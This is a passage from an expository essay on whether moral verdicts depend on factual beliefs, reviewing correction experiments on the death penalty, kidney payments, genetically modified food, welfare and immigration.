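Royzman and colleagues accept that this may happen. They cite Gray, Schein and Ward (2014), who argue that people perceive harm quickly and automatically wherever they perceive a wrong, even in acts that researchers chose for being harmless, such as defiling a corpse. If that is right, the students sincerely believed that the siblings would suffer, and had believed it before anyone asked for reasons, rather than making it up as an excuse. But even a sincere, immediate belief can result from the verdict, in which case refuting it may not change the verdict.

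Both views leave something unexplained. If harm is an afterthought, it is puzzling that ten of the 14 students who had no reason to condemn the siblings did not condemn them, and that doubts about the siblings' relationship predicted the students' verdicts better than their disgust did. Those who think that harm comes first have to explain what made the students confident about the future of two invented people, and why five of the seven students in the interview study who had no objection also expected bad consequences. Expecting some harm was evidently not enough to make a student condemn the act.

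### Moral arguments that change factual beliefs

Better evidence that a verdict can produce a belief comes from experiments that change the verdict without giving anyone new facts. Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto began with a survey, reported in *What Dilemma?* (2013), about capital punishment, the forceful interrogation of suspected terrorists, embryonic stem cell research and teaching high-school students about condoms. The participants, who numbered 1,567 according to the magazine Pacific Standard's *Red ‘Facts,’ Blue ‘Facts’*, rated how wrong each policy was in itself, whatever its results, and then answered factual questions, such as whether executions deter crime.

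The more wrong people thought a policy was in itself, the fewer benefits and the more drawbacks they expected from it. This held for all four issues and on both political sides. Opponents of the death penalty tended to doubt that it deters crime, and people who thought it wrong to teach teenagers about condoms tended to doubt that doing so does much good. Few participants took the more awkward position that a policy is wrong but works.

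Participants may have produced these correlations by ignoring the instruction to set results aside and calling the death penalty wrong because they thought it did no good. In *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, Liu, Wojcik and Ditto answer this objection with an experiment from the 2013 paper. Participants gave their moral and factual views on capital punishment before and after reading an essay for or against it. The essays argued only about whether execution is right in itself and did not mention its costs or benefits, yet they changed participants' factual beliefs as well as their moral views. Readers of the essay against the death penalty became less inclined to think that it prevents crime and more inclined to think that it kills innocent people. The other essay had the opposite effects.

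Some of these readers may have remembered evidence rather than invented it. An essay on the wrongness of execution could remind someone of a wrongful conviction he had heard about. The change in beliefs about deterrence is harder to explain this way, because most people never learned any crime statistics that the essay could remind them of.

Thomas, Stanford and Sarnecka (2016) found something similar in *No Child Left Alone*, where participants had to estimate the danger themselves. They read about a parent who was away from a child and judged how much danger the child was in. The child's situation stayed the same, but the parent's reason for being away varied. Participants thought the child was in more danger when they disapproved of the reason, such as meeting a lover. They thought the child was safer when an accident kept the parent away, even though that parent had no chance to take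 precautions. This counts against defending their estimates on the grounds that a selfish parent is more likely to have overlooked some hazard.

These experiments show that condemning something can make people believe it does more harm, but not that new facts leave verdicts unchanged. Liu and colleagues hold that beliefs and moral evaluations adjust to each other until they fit. The strongest version of the rival account, on which verdicts never depend on the facts people cite, is also hard to reconcile with Wainryb's interviews, where verdicts on spanking tended to change with what respondents supposed about its effects. How far a particular verdict depends on a particular belief should therefore be measured case by case.

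### The arithmetic of a correction experiment

In a *correction experiment*, researchers give accurate information to a random part of their participants and compare their verdicts with those of the rest. Suppose that a thousand people rate how dangerous it is for a nine-year-old to spend half an hour alone in a park, and how wrong it is for a parent to allow it, both from 0 to 100. Half of them, picked at random, first read a leaflet of accident statistics. The invented results are:

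| | Danger | Wrongness |
|---|---|---|
| Average without the leaflet | 55 | 70 |
| Average with the leaflet | 35 | 66 |
| Difference | −20 | −4 |

The 20-point difference in perceived danger is the *belief change*, which researchers measure separately from the verdict. Dividing the change in the verdict by the change in the belief gives −4 / −20 = 0.2, so the verdict moved 0.2 points for each point the belief moved.

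This figure comes from an experiment that randomly selected who read the leaflet, so earlier leniency cannot explain why the readers saw less danger. A survey could not have ruled that out, because a correlation between the two attitudes does not show which caused the other.

The ratio is an average, so different patterns of response can produce the same figure. A ratio of 0.2 could mean that all the readers became slightly more lenient, or that a fifth of them judged the parent by the danger alone and lowered their ratings by the full 20 points while the rest did not change theirs. The ratio also depends on the rating scale, so 0.2 does not mean that danger accounts for a fifth of the verdict. If the researchers had measured wrongness on a scale from 0 to 200, the same opinions would have given a ratio of 0.4. Comparing the ratios from two studies therefore makes sense only if the studies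 used comparable scales.

Calculating the ratio also requires assuming that the information affects the verdict only through the belief in question. Economists call this assumption the exclusion restriction. Suppose the leaflet also quotes a likeable mother who lets her son play alone, and sympathy for her accounts for three of the four points. The belief about danger then accounts for one point, and the true ratio is 1/20, or 0.05. The calculated ratio can also be too low, if some readers resent being lectured and therefore condemn the parent more harshly.

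Researchers cannot prove that the assumption holds, but they can look for violations by showing a third group the likeable mother without the statistics, or by asking everyone how they feel about parents like her. Liu and Ditto's essay experiment relies on the reverse assumption, that the essay changes people's factual beliefs only through their moral views. An essay that reminds people of wrongful convictions would violate this assumption by changing their factual beliefs directly.

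### When the verdict does not move

If readers of the leaflet instead condemn the parent as much as everyone else does, the leaflet could have failed to change their belief, or their verdict could not depend on that belief. Telling which requires measuring whether the belief changed.

If readers still think the park is as dangerous as the others do, the experiment has not tested whether their verdict depends on the danger. The ratio would be zero divided by zero, which is undefined. People also cling to beliefs that have no moral importance, so this result would not show that readers keep the belief because it justifies their verdict, as the rival account predicts. Royzman and colleagues describe a 1980 study in which Anderson, Lepper and Ross gave participants invented cases suggesting either that people who take risks make better firefighters or that they make worse ones. Even after the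 researchers told them that the evidence was worthless, the participants went on judging much as if it were sound.

If readers do come to see less danger and still condemn the parent, the ratio is zero, which is evidence that their verdict did not depend on how dangerous they thought the park was. Likewise, retributive support for the death penalty does not depend on whether people believe it deters crime. Experiments that manipulate people's belief in free will similarly have little or no effect on how they judge wrongdoers. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) suggest that this is because when people blame someone, they ask whether that person had a choice rather than consulting a general theory of free will.

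Finding no change in the verdict is stronger evidence that it doesn't depend on the belief when the margin of error is small and the belief changed a lot. Suppose the estimated change in the verdict is zero, give or take three points. If the belief moved by 20 points, the verdict probably moved by no more than 3/20, or 0.15, of a point for each point of change in the belief. If the belief moved by only four points, that ratio could be as high as 3/4, so the experiment has hardly tested whether the verdict depends on the belief.

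Even a precisely estimated effect of zero does not show that people made up the fact to justify their verdict. Their verdict may rest on a principle that never required the belief, or on a second belief that is enough by itself, as with the Saxon judge who also believed in the pact with the devil.

### Suppositions and replacement reasons

A stipulation test avoids the problem of the stubborn belief, but participants may fail to suppose what they are told, as the story of Julie and Mark showed. The same can happen with the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing a large man off a bridge would stop a runaway trolley and save several people on the track. *Decisions in moral dilemmas*, a study of how people estimate the odds in such stories, points out that a person may refuse to push him because she doubts that his body would stop the trolley, even if it looks as if she refuses because she thinks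 killing is wrong whatever the consequences. Liu and Ditto found that people who thought pushing him was inherently wrong also thought the plan less likely to work.

Researchers should therefore ask participants afterwards what they took to be true in the story. This check matters just as much when the participant is an AI model. Researchers should also specify the risk, not only the outcome. If Wainryb's respondents had supposed only that one spanking taught one boy nothing, they could still have approved of it as a reasonable attempt.

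Another test is to refute someone's reason and see whether a new one takes its place. Haidt describes experiments in which Paul Rozin and Carol Nemeroff dipped a cockroach into a glass of juice and asked people why they would not drink it. They usually said that cockroaches carry germs. When the researchers told them that this one was sterile, many could no longer give a reason, but nobody changed their mind, so germs were evidently not what had put them off.

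Moral reasons are harder to test this way, because people often have several from the start. A student who mentions inbreeding, hears about the contraception and then mentions the parents' distress may have had both reasons in mind all along. The students Royzman and colleagues interviewed listed about two reasons each before the interviewer challenged any. So researchers need to record people's reasons and related factual beliefs before correcting any of them.

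Suppose a man says he supports the death penalty only because it deters murder, and he guesses that an execution costs the state more than a life sentence. He then sees good evidence that the death penalty deters nobody. If deterrence was his reason, he should support it less, and his guess about the cost should not change. If his support doesn't change and he now thinks executions save money, despite learning nothing new about their cost, his verdict is probably producing his beliefs.

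## What happened when facts about risk and harm were corrected

Since the 1970s, researchers have tested whether supporters of the death penalty change their minds when given new facts about it, an idea they took from Justice Thurgood Marshall. In *Furman v. Georgia*, the US Supreme Court struck down Georgia's system of capital punishment. In a concurring opinion, Marshall (1972) argued that the death penalty broke the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishments, partly because Americans found it morally unacceptable. He thought a poll could not settle whether they did, because most citizens knew almost nothing about the subject. The test he proposed was whether people who knew the penalty's purposes and drawbacks "would find the penalty shocking, unjust, and unacceptable", and he was confident that they would.

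### Marshall's three claims

Later researchers drew three claims from the opinion and called them the Marshall hypotheses:

1. The public knows little about the death penalty.
2. An informed public would reject it.
3. Information will not move people who support it as retribution, that is, because they think murderers deserve to die.

The claim about retribution differs slightly from what Marshall wrote. He worried that a desire for retribution might stop an informed citizen from condemning executions, but he expected the great mass of citizens to condemn them anyway. He thought that nobody had ever seriously defended retribution as a goal of American society, and he could not believe that Americans would knowingly support vengeance that served no purpose. If retributive supporters do not change their minds when informed, that confirms the Marshall hypothesis but counts against Marshall's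 own prediction.

He also wrote that the facts about deterrence and cost would almost surely convince the average citizen that the death penalty was unwise, but might not convince him that it was morally reprehensible. Most of the later surveys don't make this distinction, so someone who tells a pollster that he no longer favours executions may mean only that they waste money.

Marshall maintained his argument when states passed new death penalty laws after 1972. In his 1976 dissent in *Gregg v. Georgia*, he admitted that the new laws had a significant bearing on what Americans found acceptable, but said they were not conclusive, because the public was still uninformed.

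Support for the death penalty was a consensus verdict in 1994, when 80 per cent of Americans favoured it. By 2025 support had fallen to 52 per cent, according to the Gallup polls that Bonner (2026) cites in *New Analysis of Racial Bias and Death Eligibility in 2025*. The Death Penalty Information Center reports that in May 2025, 56 per cent told Gallup that the penalty was morally acceptable and 35 per cent that it was not. Republicans were more likely to find it acceptable (72 per cent) than Democrats (41 per cent).

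### Which of the facts are settled

Marshall's best-known factual claim was that executions deter murder no better than life imprisonment. He relied on the criminologist Thorsten Sellin, who had compared similar states with and without the death penalty and found similar murder rates. Marshall acknowledged that this evidence was weakened because the statistics counted all homicides, including those not punishable by death, and missed some murders that passed for accidents or suicides. He thought opponents of the death penalty had made their case by clear and convincing evidence, though not beyond reasonable doubt.

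After forty more years of statistical research, a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the evidence in *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (2012) and concluded that it still could not tell whether capital punishment lowers the murder rate, raises it or has no effect. It is therefore a mistake to say that studies have proved that executions deter murder, but the belief that they do has not been proved false. Teaching that executions don't deter murder also goes beyond the evidence.

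Wrongful death sentences are much better documented. *Executing the Innocent* (Clarke, Lambert and Whitt, 2001) cites Illinois, which had executed twelve people by the spring of 1999 and had exonerated thirteen others from death row by the end of 2000. A university journalism class was responsible for two of those thirteen releases. The belief that courts never condemn an innocent person is therefore false. No one knows how many innocent people states have executed. Marshall was certain that there had been some, but he left open whether there had been many.

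However, few people seem to have held the mistaken belief in its simple form. Clarke and colleagues cite a survey by Weinstock and Schwartz of 707 undergraduates, in which 63 per cent of those who supported the death penalty already believed that innocent people had been executed, and 61 per cent of supporters said it was unacceptable to execute any innocent person. Since these figures add up to 124 per cent, at least 24 per cent of supporters held both beliefs and supported the penalty anyway. Telling them that courts make mistakes would not correct a false belief. If a leaflet on wrongful convictions changes such a person's mind, it has either raised their estimate of how often they happen or made them think about something they already knew.

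### The first tests

Austin Sarat and Neil Vidmar ran the earliest test in Amherst, Massachusetts, and published it in 1976. Clarke and colleagues recount that 181 randomly chosen residents each received one of four essays. One attacked the argument that the death penalty deters crime, another described discrimination, botched executions and the strain of years on death row, a third combined the two, and a fourth covered an unrelated topic. Support for the death penalty fell substantially among people who read about it, but not enough for a majority to oppose it. People who strongly endorsed retribution hardly changed their views.

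A Canadian test in 1981 produced the most dramatic result on record. Vidmar and Dittenhoffer had students read a 3,500-word essay and further material in the library, then discuss it in groups. About half favoured the death penalty at the start. At the end, 24 per cent favoured it and 71 per cent opposed it. But only 39 students took part in the whole study, so a few changed minds made a large difference to the percentages.

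Robert Bohm, a criminologist, taught whole courses on the death penalty. *Knowledge and death penalty opinion* (Bohm, Clark and Aveni, 1991) covered 272 students at a university in Alabama. Of these, 190 took a four-week class on the death penalty, with ten hours of teaching a week, and the other 82 took different courses. The students knew little about the penalty at the outset, as Marshall had said of the public. Support fell modestly among those who took the class, but most still supported the penalty at the end. Bohm and colleagues concluded that some of their tests supported the claim about an informed public and others did not. Supporters who scored low on a list of retributive statements became significantly less supportive, but those who scored high showed no significant change.

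*Influence of Knowledge on Reasons for Death Penalty Opinions* (Bohm, Clark and Aveni, 1990) examined whether the class changed the beliefs behind the verdict, using six reasons that 71 undergraduates gave for their views. The class made no significant difference to five of them, including deterrence and retribution. The only reason that changed significantly was how the penalty works in practice, which covered racial discrimination, arbitrary sentencing and the execution of innocent people. Four weeks of teaching that included the research on deterrence apparently did not weaken deterrence as a reason. These classes therefore provide very little evidence of what students would think if they stopped believing in deterrence.

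*Comparison of Uninformed and Informed Death Penalty Opinions* (Wright, Bohm and Jamieson, 1995) repeated the exercise with 106 undergraduates in North Carolina, 38 of them in the death penalty class. Support for the death penalty fell slightly. It fell further when the students could choose a guaranteed life sentence without parole instead, so both the teaching and the wording of the question mattered.

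To find out whether the changes lasted, Bohm and two colleagues surveyed former students again about two and three years after the class (Bohm, Vogel and Maisto, 1993, *Knowledge and Death Penalty Opinion*). In Bohm's follow-up work, changed opinions tended to return to where they had started, according to *The Impact of Specific Knowledge on Death Penalty Opposition* (Harmon, Falco and Taylor, 2022). In a class of 23 taught by Marla Sandys, changed opinions had not returned to their starting point after a year. Most of the other tests ended with the lesson or the term.

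### Ten minutes on wrongful convictions

Clarke and colleagues argue that if retributive supporters of the death penalty really are immovable, it may be because researchers have been showing them facts that do not matter to them. Someone who thinks murderers deserve death need not care whether executions deter anyone, but he does need the person executed to be a murderer. He relies on a factual premise about guilt, as the judge in a witch trial relied on one about sorcery, and evidence that courts convict the wrong people bears directly on that premise.

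In the autumn of 1999, researchers asked criminal justice students at a university in the Midwest how strongly they favoured or opposed the death penalty, on a scale from 1 (very strongly in favour) to 7 (very strongly opposed). Each student then spent about ten minutes reading one of three randomly assigned essays, and answered again.

| Subject of the essay | Average before | Average after | Change |
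|---|---|---|---|
| Why societies punish (control) | 3.36 | 3.42 | 0.06 |
| Research on deterrence | 3.16 | 3.54 | 0.38 |
| Wrongful death sentences | 3.53 | 4.07 | 0.54 |

Among the 107 students who read an essay about wrongful death sentences, the share in favour of the death penalty fell from 55 to 46 per cent and the share opposed rose from 28 to 37 per cent. Both shares stayed the same in the control group of 103. Because students were randomly assigned to the groups, the essay probably caused the change. The researchers also asked students whether their views on the chances of executing an innocent person had changed, but analysed only the question about support. Without the size of the change in belief, we can't compare it with the change in support to see how strongly the verdict depended on the belief.

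Clarke and colleagues concluded that information about wrongful convictions affects people's attitudes more than information about deterrence, because only the innocence group differed significantly from the control group after reading. That comparison doesn't account for the groups' starting attitudes. The students who read about deterrence had supported the death penalty most strongly beforehand, so their support could fall a long way and still end up close to the control group's. Once the control group's small drift is subtracted, the deterrence essay moved its readers by 0.32 and the innocence essay by 0.48. With about a hundred students in each group, that difference could easily be chance. Lambert and Clarke (2001), in *The Impact of Information on an Individual's Support of the Death Penalty*, reported the same contrast among 730 students at a Michigan university, but these probably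 include the students in the table, in which case the result isn't fully independent confirmation.

The experiment also did not test retributive supporters separately. Clarke and colleagues thought many of the students were probably retributivists, and support fell across the whole scale, including among strong supporters. This fits their argument but does not prove it, because strong supporters may be thinking mainly of deterrence.

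The essay's information was also easy to misread. It used a ratio common in the research literature, one exoneration for every five to seven executions. Both counts come from a much larger number of death sentences, so the ratio does not mean that one in six of the people executed was innocent. A student reading quickly could easily take it that way and so replace one false belief with another.

### Later classes

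Cochran and Chamlin (2005), in *Can Information Change Public Opinion?*, followed Bohm's model with 70 undergraduates in Florida, who took 42 hours of classes over six weeks. The students learned a good deal, and those who learned more tended to become less supportive of the death penalty. Retributive supporters were no more resistant than anyone else, contrary to what Bohm had found in Alabama. The study had no comparison class, so Cochran and Chamlin could not separate the effect of the teaching from that of whatever else the students read or heard that summer.

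The earlier studies had given only supporters of the death penalty reasons to change their minds. *Testing the Marshall Hypothesis and its antithesis* (2010) gave 187 undergraduates information either for or against the penalty. Opponents became significantly less opposed, a shift in the direction Marshall had not expected, while supporters did not change significantly. Because the study compared only support before and after, it does not show whether supporters disbelieved what they read or believed it and thought it irrelevant.

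*Knowledge and Death Penalty Opinion* (Lee, Bohm and Pazzani, 2014) compared students in a semester-long death penalty class with students in another criminal justice class. The students became better informed, but death penalty supporters did not change their opinions. The researchers expected this of supporters who scored high on retribution, but were surprised to find it among those who scored low. Students' commitment to retribution did not change either.

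Harmon and colleagues found more support for Marshall among 122 students at a small Catholic university in the north-east. One instructor taught all the classes, assigned material from both sides and tried to hide her own view. The students' average score on 18 factual questions rose from 8.84 at the beginning of the semester to 11.5 at the end. They also rated how far they supported the death penalty for a range of crimes, such as killing a child or a police officer, on eleven items scored from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning more opposition. Their average total rose from 30.3 to 32.45, still below the neutral point of 33, so the average student still slightly favoured the penalty.

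Measured in standard deviations of the students' starting scores, knowledge rose by 0.94 and opposition by 0.19, about a fifth as much. Students were no less willing at the end than at the start to say that they could witness an execution or carry one out.

Harmon and colleagues then looked for the facts that had made the difference. Students who answered correctly about cost, deterrence or the tendency of societies to abolish the death penalty were more opposed to it than students who answered wrongly. Knowledge about innocence made no significant difference, although the course devoted a whole unit to it. This doesn't really contradict Clarke and colleagues, because the comparison is between students who knew a fact at the end of the course and students who did not, and the two groups may have differed before it began. Opponents of executions may be more willing to believe that executions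 fail to deter, as Liu and Ditto's respondents were. The National Research Council also thought the evidence could not support the answer on deterrence that was counted as correct.

In *Does depth of information matter?*, Harmon, Taylor and colleagues (2024) later compared 168 students across a semester-long course on the death penalty, an introductory course with a week of lectures on it, and a sociology class that did not discuss it. Students in the full course were more likely to learn more about the death penalty and to become more opposed to it. More teaching may well change more minds, but the students in the two death penalty groups may also have differed in how open they were to persuasion, because those in the full course had chosen to spend a semester on the subject, whereas those in the introductory course covered it because it was on the syllabus.

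### Why the classes disagree

A small true effect would explain much of the disagreement between studies. If a semester of balanced teaching moves opinion as little as Harmon and colleagues measured, and opinions vary as much as they did in that study, a study would need about 200 students in the class and 200 in a comparison group for an 80% chance of detecting the change. Bohm's comparison group in Alabama had 82 students, and the one in North Carolina had 68. Studies of that size will find a significant change in some years and none in others, even if the teaching always has the same effect.

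The students also chose their courses. Someone who enrols in a class on the death penalty is probably more interested in the subject than most people, and may already have doubts or a firm view to defend. A comparison class helps account for outside events, such as a notorious murder trial during the term, but it cannot make the two groups of students alike. Only the essay studies assigned information at random, and a ten-minute essay gives people far less information than Marshall's fully informed citizen would have.

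Slanted materials also make these results hard to interpret. The assigned text in Bohm's early classes was *The Death Penalty in America*, edited by Hugo Adam Bedau, a philosopher who spent much of his career opposing executions. Students may have changed their views because of the facts in the book or because of how it presented them. A teacher's known opinion could also sway students, especially those who expect a grade from her. Harmon and colleagues suggest that their effect was so small partly because they taught neutrally. If so, some of the larger changes in other studies were responses to advocacy. The 2010 experiment shows that advocacy can also move people toward supporting the death penalty.

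Giving people the same evidence doesn't ensure that they reach the same belief. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty and showed them conflicting research on deterrence. Both sides became more convinced of their original views, because each found fault with the studies it disliked.

The conflict over retributive supporters may come partly from how researchers identified them, which was by asking students whether they agreed with statements about what criminals deserve. A student who strongly favours executions for any reason is likely to agree that murderers deserve to die, so a high score may reflect the strength of his support as much as the principle behind it. High scorers might then resist new information because of the strength of their support rather than a belief in retribution. In a 1983 survey of 500 Californians,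 which Clarke and colleagues describe, Phoebe Ellsworth and Lee Ross asked more directly what people would think if they turned out to be wrong about deterrence. Most said that their view of the death penalty would stay the same. This is a stipulation test, so people may misjudge how they would react. But the result agrees with the modest effects of the classes, and it suggests that many supporters' views never depended on deterrence.

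### Paying people for their kidneys

Paying someone for a kidney is a crime in the United States and legal only in Iran. Thousands of patients die each year waiting for a transplant. Many people object to payment on moral grounds, for instance because they think it exploits poor donors or offends human dignity.

In *Sacred Values?*, Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2015) tested whether this objection depends on beliefs about how much good payment would do. They surveyed 3,417 US residents and gave some of them information on how a regulated payment system could help relieve the shortage. Support for payment was 52 per cent without the information and 71 per cent with it. This 19-point difference is far larger than any change in opinion that a semester-long course on the death penalty has reliably produced.

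The survey shows that many people's verdicts change when someone describes a benefit to them, but it does not show how many had held a false belief beforehand. It is hard to say what the false belief would be, because no one has run a system of payments for kidneys in the United States. A participant who doubted that payment would produce many more kidneys was not ignoring any established fact. The survey also did not overturn a consensus, since a slight majority favoured payment even without the information.

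In their next study, *Paying for Kidneys?* (2019), Elias, Lacetera and Macis told participants how many extra transplants to assume a payment system would produce. They recruited 2,666 Americans and first gave them all the same account of kidney disease, donation and the law. Each participant then considered one randomly assigned payment system. The donor would receive either $30,000 or $100,000, in cash or in another form such as tuition vouchers, paid by either a public agency or the patient. Participants said whether they would prefer this system to the present one if it produced no extra transplants, and then if it produced various larger numbers, up to enough for everyone who needed one.

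Support for payment was 57 per cent if it produced no extra transplants and about 70 per cent if it produced enough for everyone. About 46 per cent favoured payment whatever the gain, and 21 per cent opposed it whatever the gain. Another 18 per cent opposed it when the gain was small but favoured it when the gain was large enough. Only this last group's verdict clearly depended on the number of transplants. They changed their verdict in response to a supposed gain, however, and had not had a mistaken belief corrected.

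Elias and colleagues describe the choice with a simple formula. Let *P* be how much a person likes or dislikes the system in itself, *Q* the number of extra transplants, and *b* the value she places on each one. Her overall opinion of the system is then

*U* = *P* + *bQ*

and she supports it if *U* is at least zero. Suppose that a woman dislikes payment enough to put *P* at −10 and values every thousand extra transplants at 0.5. She will switch at 20,000 transplants, since 0.5 × 20 = 10. If her dislike is −100, she will need 200,000. A survey that offers her no more than 50,000 will record her as opposed whatever the gain, although she has a price like anyone else and the survey has merely failed to reach it. So some of the 21 per cent may have been weighing the transplants all along. Others may truly have given them no weight, or even have thought that more transplants of this kind would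 make matters worse.

Participants who said they opposed payment also tended to act on that view when money was at stake. Participants could gain or lose a little money by deciding whether the researchers should donate to a foundation that favours paying donors. Of those who had opposed payment at every level of gain, 21.4 per cent agreed to the donation, compared with 42.9 per cent of the other participants.

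Who paid mattered about as much as how many patients benefited. Support was some 15 percentage points lower when the patient paid than when a public agency did, while going from no extra transplants to enough for everyone raised it by about 13 points. The amount of money made no difference. Participants worried most that if patients paid, kidneys would go to those who could afford them. Someone with this worry can drop her objection to payment if the state offers to pay instead, without having learned anything about kidneys.

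### Genetically modified food and crime policy

Opponents of genetically modified food seem to be good candidates for correction. Many think it is dangerous to eat, but *Genetically Engineered Crops*, a 2016 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, found no substantiated evidence that the foods on the market were riskier to human health than conventional ones. This is reasonably good evidence that the health belief is mistaken, but it doesn't show that every worry about farming practices or corporate control is.

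Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016) argued in *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food in the United States* that most opponents would keep their view whatever the facts were. In their survey, 64 per cent of Americans opposed genetic modification of food, and 71 per cent of those opponents, or about 45 per cent of all respondents, agreed that it should be prohibited no matter what the risks and benefits were. These absolute opponents were more easily disgusted than other respondents. The survey did not correct anyone's beliefs, so it is evidence only of how people say they would respond to a correction.

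Royzman and several colleagues, who had earlier doubted that students accepted the harmless version of Julie and Mark, replied in 2020 that people oppose genetically modified food because they expect it to do harm and little good. Respondents who agree that it should be banned however small the risk may still believe the risk is large, and may choose the strongest available answer to express that belief. There is a similar doubt about people whom a survey classes as opposed to kidney payments at any price.

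Teaching people the science is a better test of whether their opposition depends on factual beliefs than asking them to declare their principles. In *Modifying attitudes about modified foods*, McPhetres and colleagues (2019) taught students about genetic modification over five weeks. The students came to see modified food as less risky, their attitudes to it improved, and they became more willing to eat it. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that most opponents ignore the evidence. But willingness to eat a food is not quite a moral verdict, and a student who would now eat a modified tomato may still think that companies should not be allowed to sell them.

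Criminologists use the term "crime control theatre" for laws that look like an obvious answer to a frightening crime but have not been shown to reduce it, such as public alerts about abducted children. *Must the Show Go On?* (Campbell and Newheiser, 2019) examined how people respond to evidence against such policies and found that their support was hard to change. Supporters of alerts may not believe the evidence, perhaps because they remember a child whom an alert seemed to save. Or they may believe it but think a community should do something for a missing child even if it seldom helps.

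### Which verdicts moved

The clearest changes came from information that mattered under a principle people already held. The likeliest reading of the Midwest result is that students who thought only murderers should die became less willing to support executions after reading that courts condemn innocent people. The Americans who changed their minds about kidney payments had already been willing to tolerate them for a large enough benefit. Deterrence research mostly failed to sway death penalty supporters who said their support did not depend on deterrence, and in Bohm's classes it seems not to have changed students' beliefs about deterrence either.

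Most of the changes in individual views were small, and whether a small change overturns a consensus depends on how many people hold the view only weakly. Readers of the innocence essay moved by an average of about half a point on a seven-point scale. That was enough to end majority support for the death penalty in that group, because a quarter of the students had favoured it only somewhat. Where most people hold the verdict firmly, a shift of the same size would leave the majority intact.

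## What happened when facts about other people were corrected

Many moral verdicts on public policy depend on beliefs about the people a policy affects. A voter can be wrong about how many immigrants live in his country and whether they work, why some people are gay, or what his neighbours and political opponents think. Correcting him about what immigrants do gives him a new fact to apply his principles to, but a correction about what his neighbours think also tells him which verdict is popular, and he may adopt it just because it is popular.

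### Who receives welfare

Scandinavians tend to approve of welfare, while many Americans are sceptical of it. The political scientists Lene Aarøe and Michael Bang Petersen suspected that this was because Americans are more inclined than Danes to picture a welfare recipient as lazy, rather than because they hold different principles about what people owe to the poor. They tested this with survey experiments in the United States and Denmark, as described by the political science site Good Authority. Some participants, chosen at random, read that a welfare recipient was lazy, others read that he was motivated to find work, and the rest learned nothing of substance about him. Everyone then answered questions about social welfare.

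Danes and Americans who read the same description of a welfare recipient gave similar answers (Aarøe and Petersen, *Just two statements can make Americans and Scandinavians agree about social welfare*, LSE, 2014). In both countries, people reacted strongly against a recipient described as lazy and were more supportive of tighter eligibility rules. They seem to share the principle that society should help people who are trying to help themselves. If so, much of the disagreement between the two countries comes from different beliefs about welfare recipients.

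The experiment is closer to a stipulation test than to a correction, because nobody told the Americans that most recipients look for work. An American who wanted to help this man could still have thought him an exception. The experiment also didn't show which country's stereotype is more accurate, and a Dane who thinks hardly anyone abuses the system may be as badly informed as an American who thinks nearly everyone does.

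### How many immigrants there are

Errors about immigrants are easier to establish, because researchers can compare people's guesses with census figures. In *Immigration and Redistribution*, Alesina, Miano and Stantcheva (2022) surveyed people in six countries. Respondents in every country greatly overestimated the number of immigrants. They also thought immigrants were less educated, more often unemployed and more reliant on government transfers than they really were.

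People who overestimate the number of immigrants also tend to view immigration less favourably. *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Hopkins, Sides and Citrin, 2016) reports experiments testing whether the overestimate causes the hostility. They were part of four national surveys of Americans and excluded Hispanic respondents. Some respondents only guessed how many of every 100 people in the country were born abroad. Others read the Census Bureau's estimate of about 12, with or without guessing first. All said whether the country should let in more or fewer immigrants, on a scale from 1 (increase a lot) to 5 (decrease a lot). The table compares people who received the figure with people who only guessed, so a positive number means the information made people more restrictive.

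| Survey | Effect of the correct figure | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 (told after guessing) | +0.24 | 0.12 |
| 2008 (told without guessing) | −0.29 | 0.14 |
| 2010, Knowledge Networks (told without guessing) | +0.23 | 0.11 |
| 2010, YouGov (told without guessing) | +0.04 | 0.10 |
| Both 2010 surveys together | +0.10 | 0.07 |

In three of the four surveys, the difference met or exceeded the usual threshold for statistical significance, but in two of those three the correct figure made people more hostile to immigration. Chance alone would seldom produce three such results out of four, so the wording or the year may have mattered. Hopkins and colleagues first suspected that people resent being corrected. Resentment would explain the 2006 result, but in the 2010 Knowledge Networks survey people became more restrictive about immigration after simply reading the figure.

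For the combined 2010 result, two standard errors either side of 0.10 gives a range from −0.04 to 0.24, so the correction probably made people no more than 0.04 points more welcoming. In one of those surveys, four extra years of education was associated with a score 0.46 points more welcoming. The correction worked no better on people who had overestimated the most, or when it concerned the respondent's own ZIP code.

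The version of the paper published in 2019 covers seven experiments over eleven years and reaches the same conclusion. John Sides, a co-author, wrote on Good Authority that the information changed what people believed. In one experiment, estimates of the immigrant population fell by six percentage points among people who saw the correct figure and by eleven among those whose own guess it corrected. Their views on immigration did not become more favourable, as one would expect if those views never depended on the number.

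Hopkins and colleagues suggest that people dislike immigration for other reasons and then guess a number to match. That may be true of some people, but Sides also notes that people overestimate the numbers of Jews, Asian Americans and gay people, so part of the error may come from difficulty with percentages. Under either explanation, people may not have based their verdict on the number. Someone who opposes immigration because he thinks immigrants take local people's jobs can learn that there are fewer immigrants than he supposed and still think they take jobs.

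### What immigrants are like

Facts about whether immigrants work and obey the law are more relevant to most people's reasons for their views on immigration. In *Does Information Change Attitudes Toward Immigrants?*, Grigorieff, Roth and Ubfal (2020) asked Americans to estimate the shares of immigrants and of undocumented immigrants in the population, and the shares of immigrants who were unemployed, in prison or unable to speak English. A random half then saw the correct figures beside their own guesses. The errors were large. On average, participants in the first sample thought about 24 per cent of immigrants were unemployed, while the figure in the American Community Survey was around 6 per cent.

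One experiment used 1,193 people chosen to match the US population in age, sex and region. Another used about 800 workers from Amazon's online labour marketplace, Mechanical Turk, and 88 per cent of them answered a second survey four weeks later. The table gives the effects in standard deviations. Higher numbers mean a more favourable view of immigrants.

| | Beliefs the five figures addressed | Views on immigration policy |
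|---|---|---|
| First sample | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Mechanical Turk sample | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| Mechanical Turk sample, four weeks later | 0.21 | 0.12 |

The beliefs changed substantially, and more than half the effect remained a month later. Participants still remembered the figures fairly well, estimating on average that immigrants made up 15 per cent of the population, when the true share was 13. The immediate effects on policy views were small enough to be due to chance. The effect after four weeks was statistically significant, but it did not differ reliably from the immediate one, so the results do not show that the effect grew over time.

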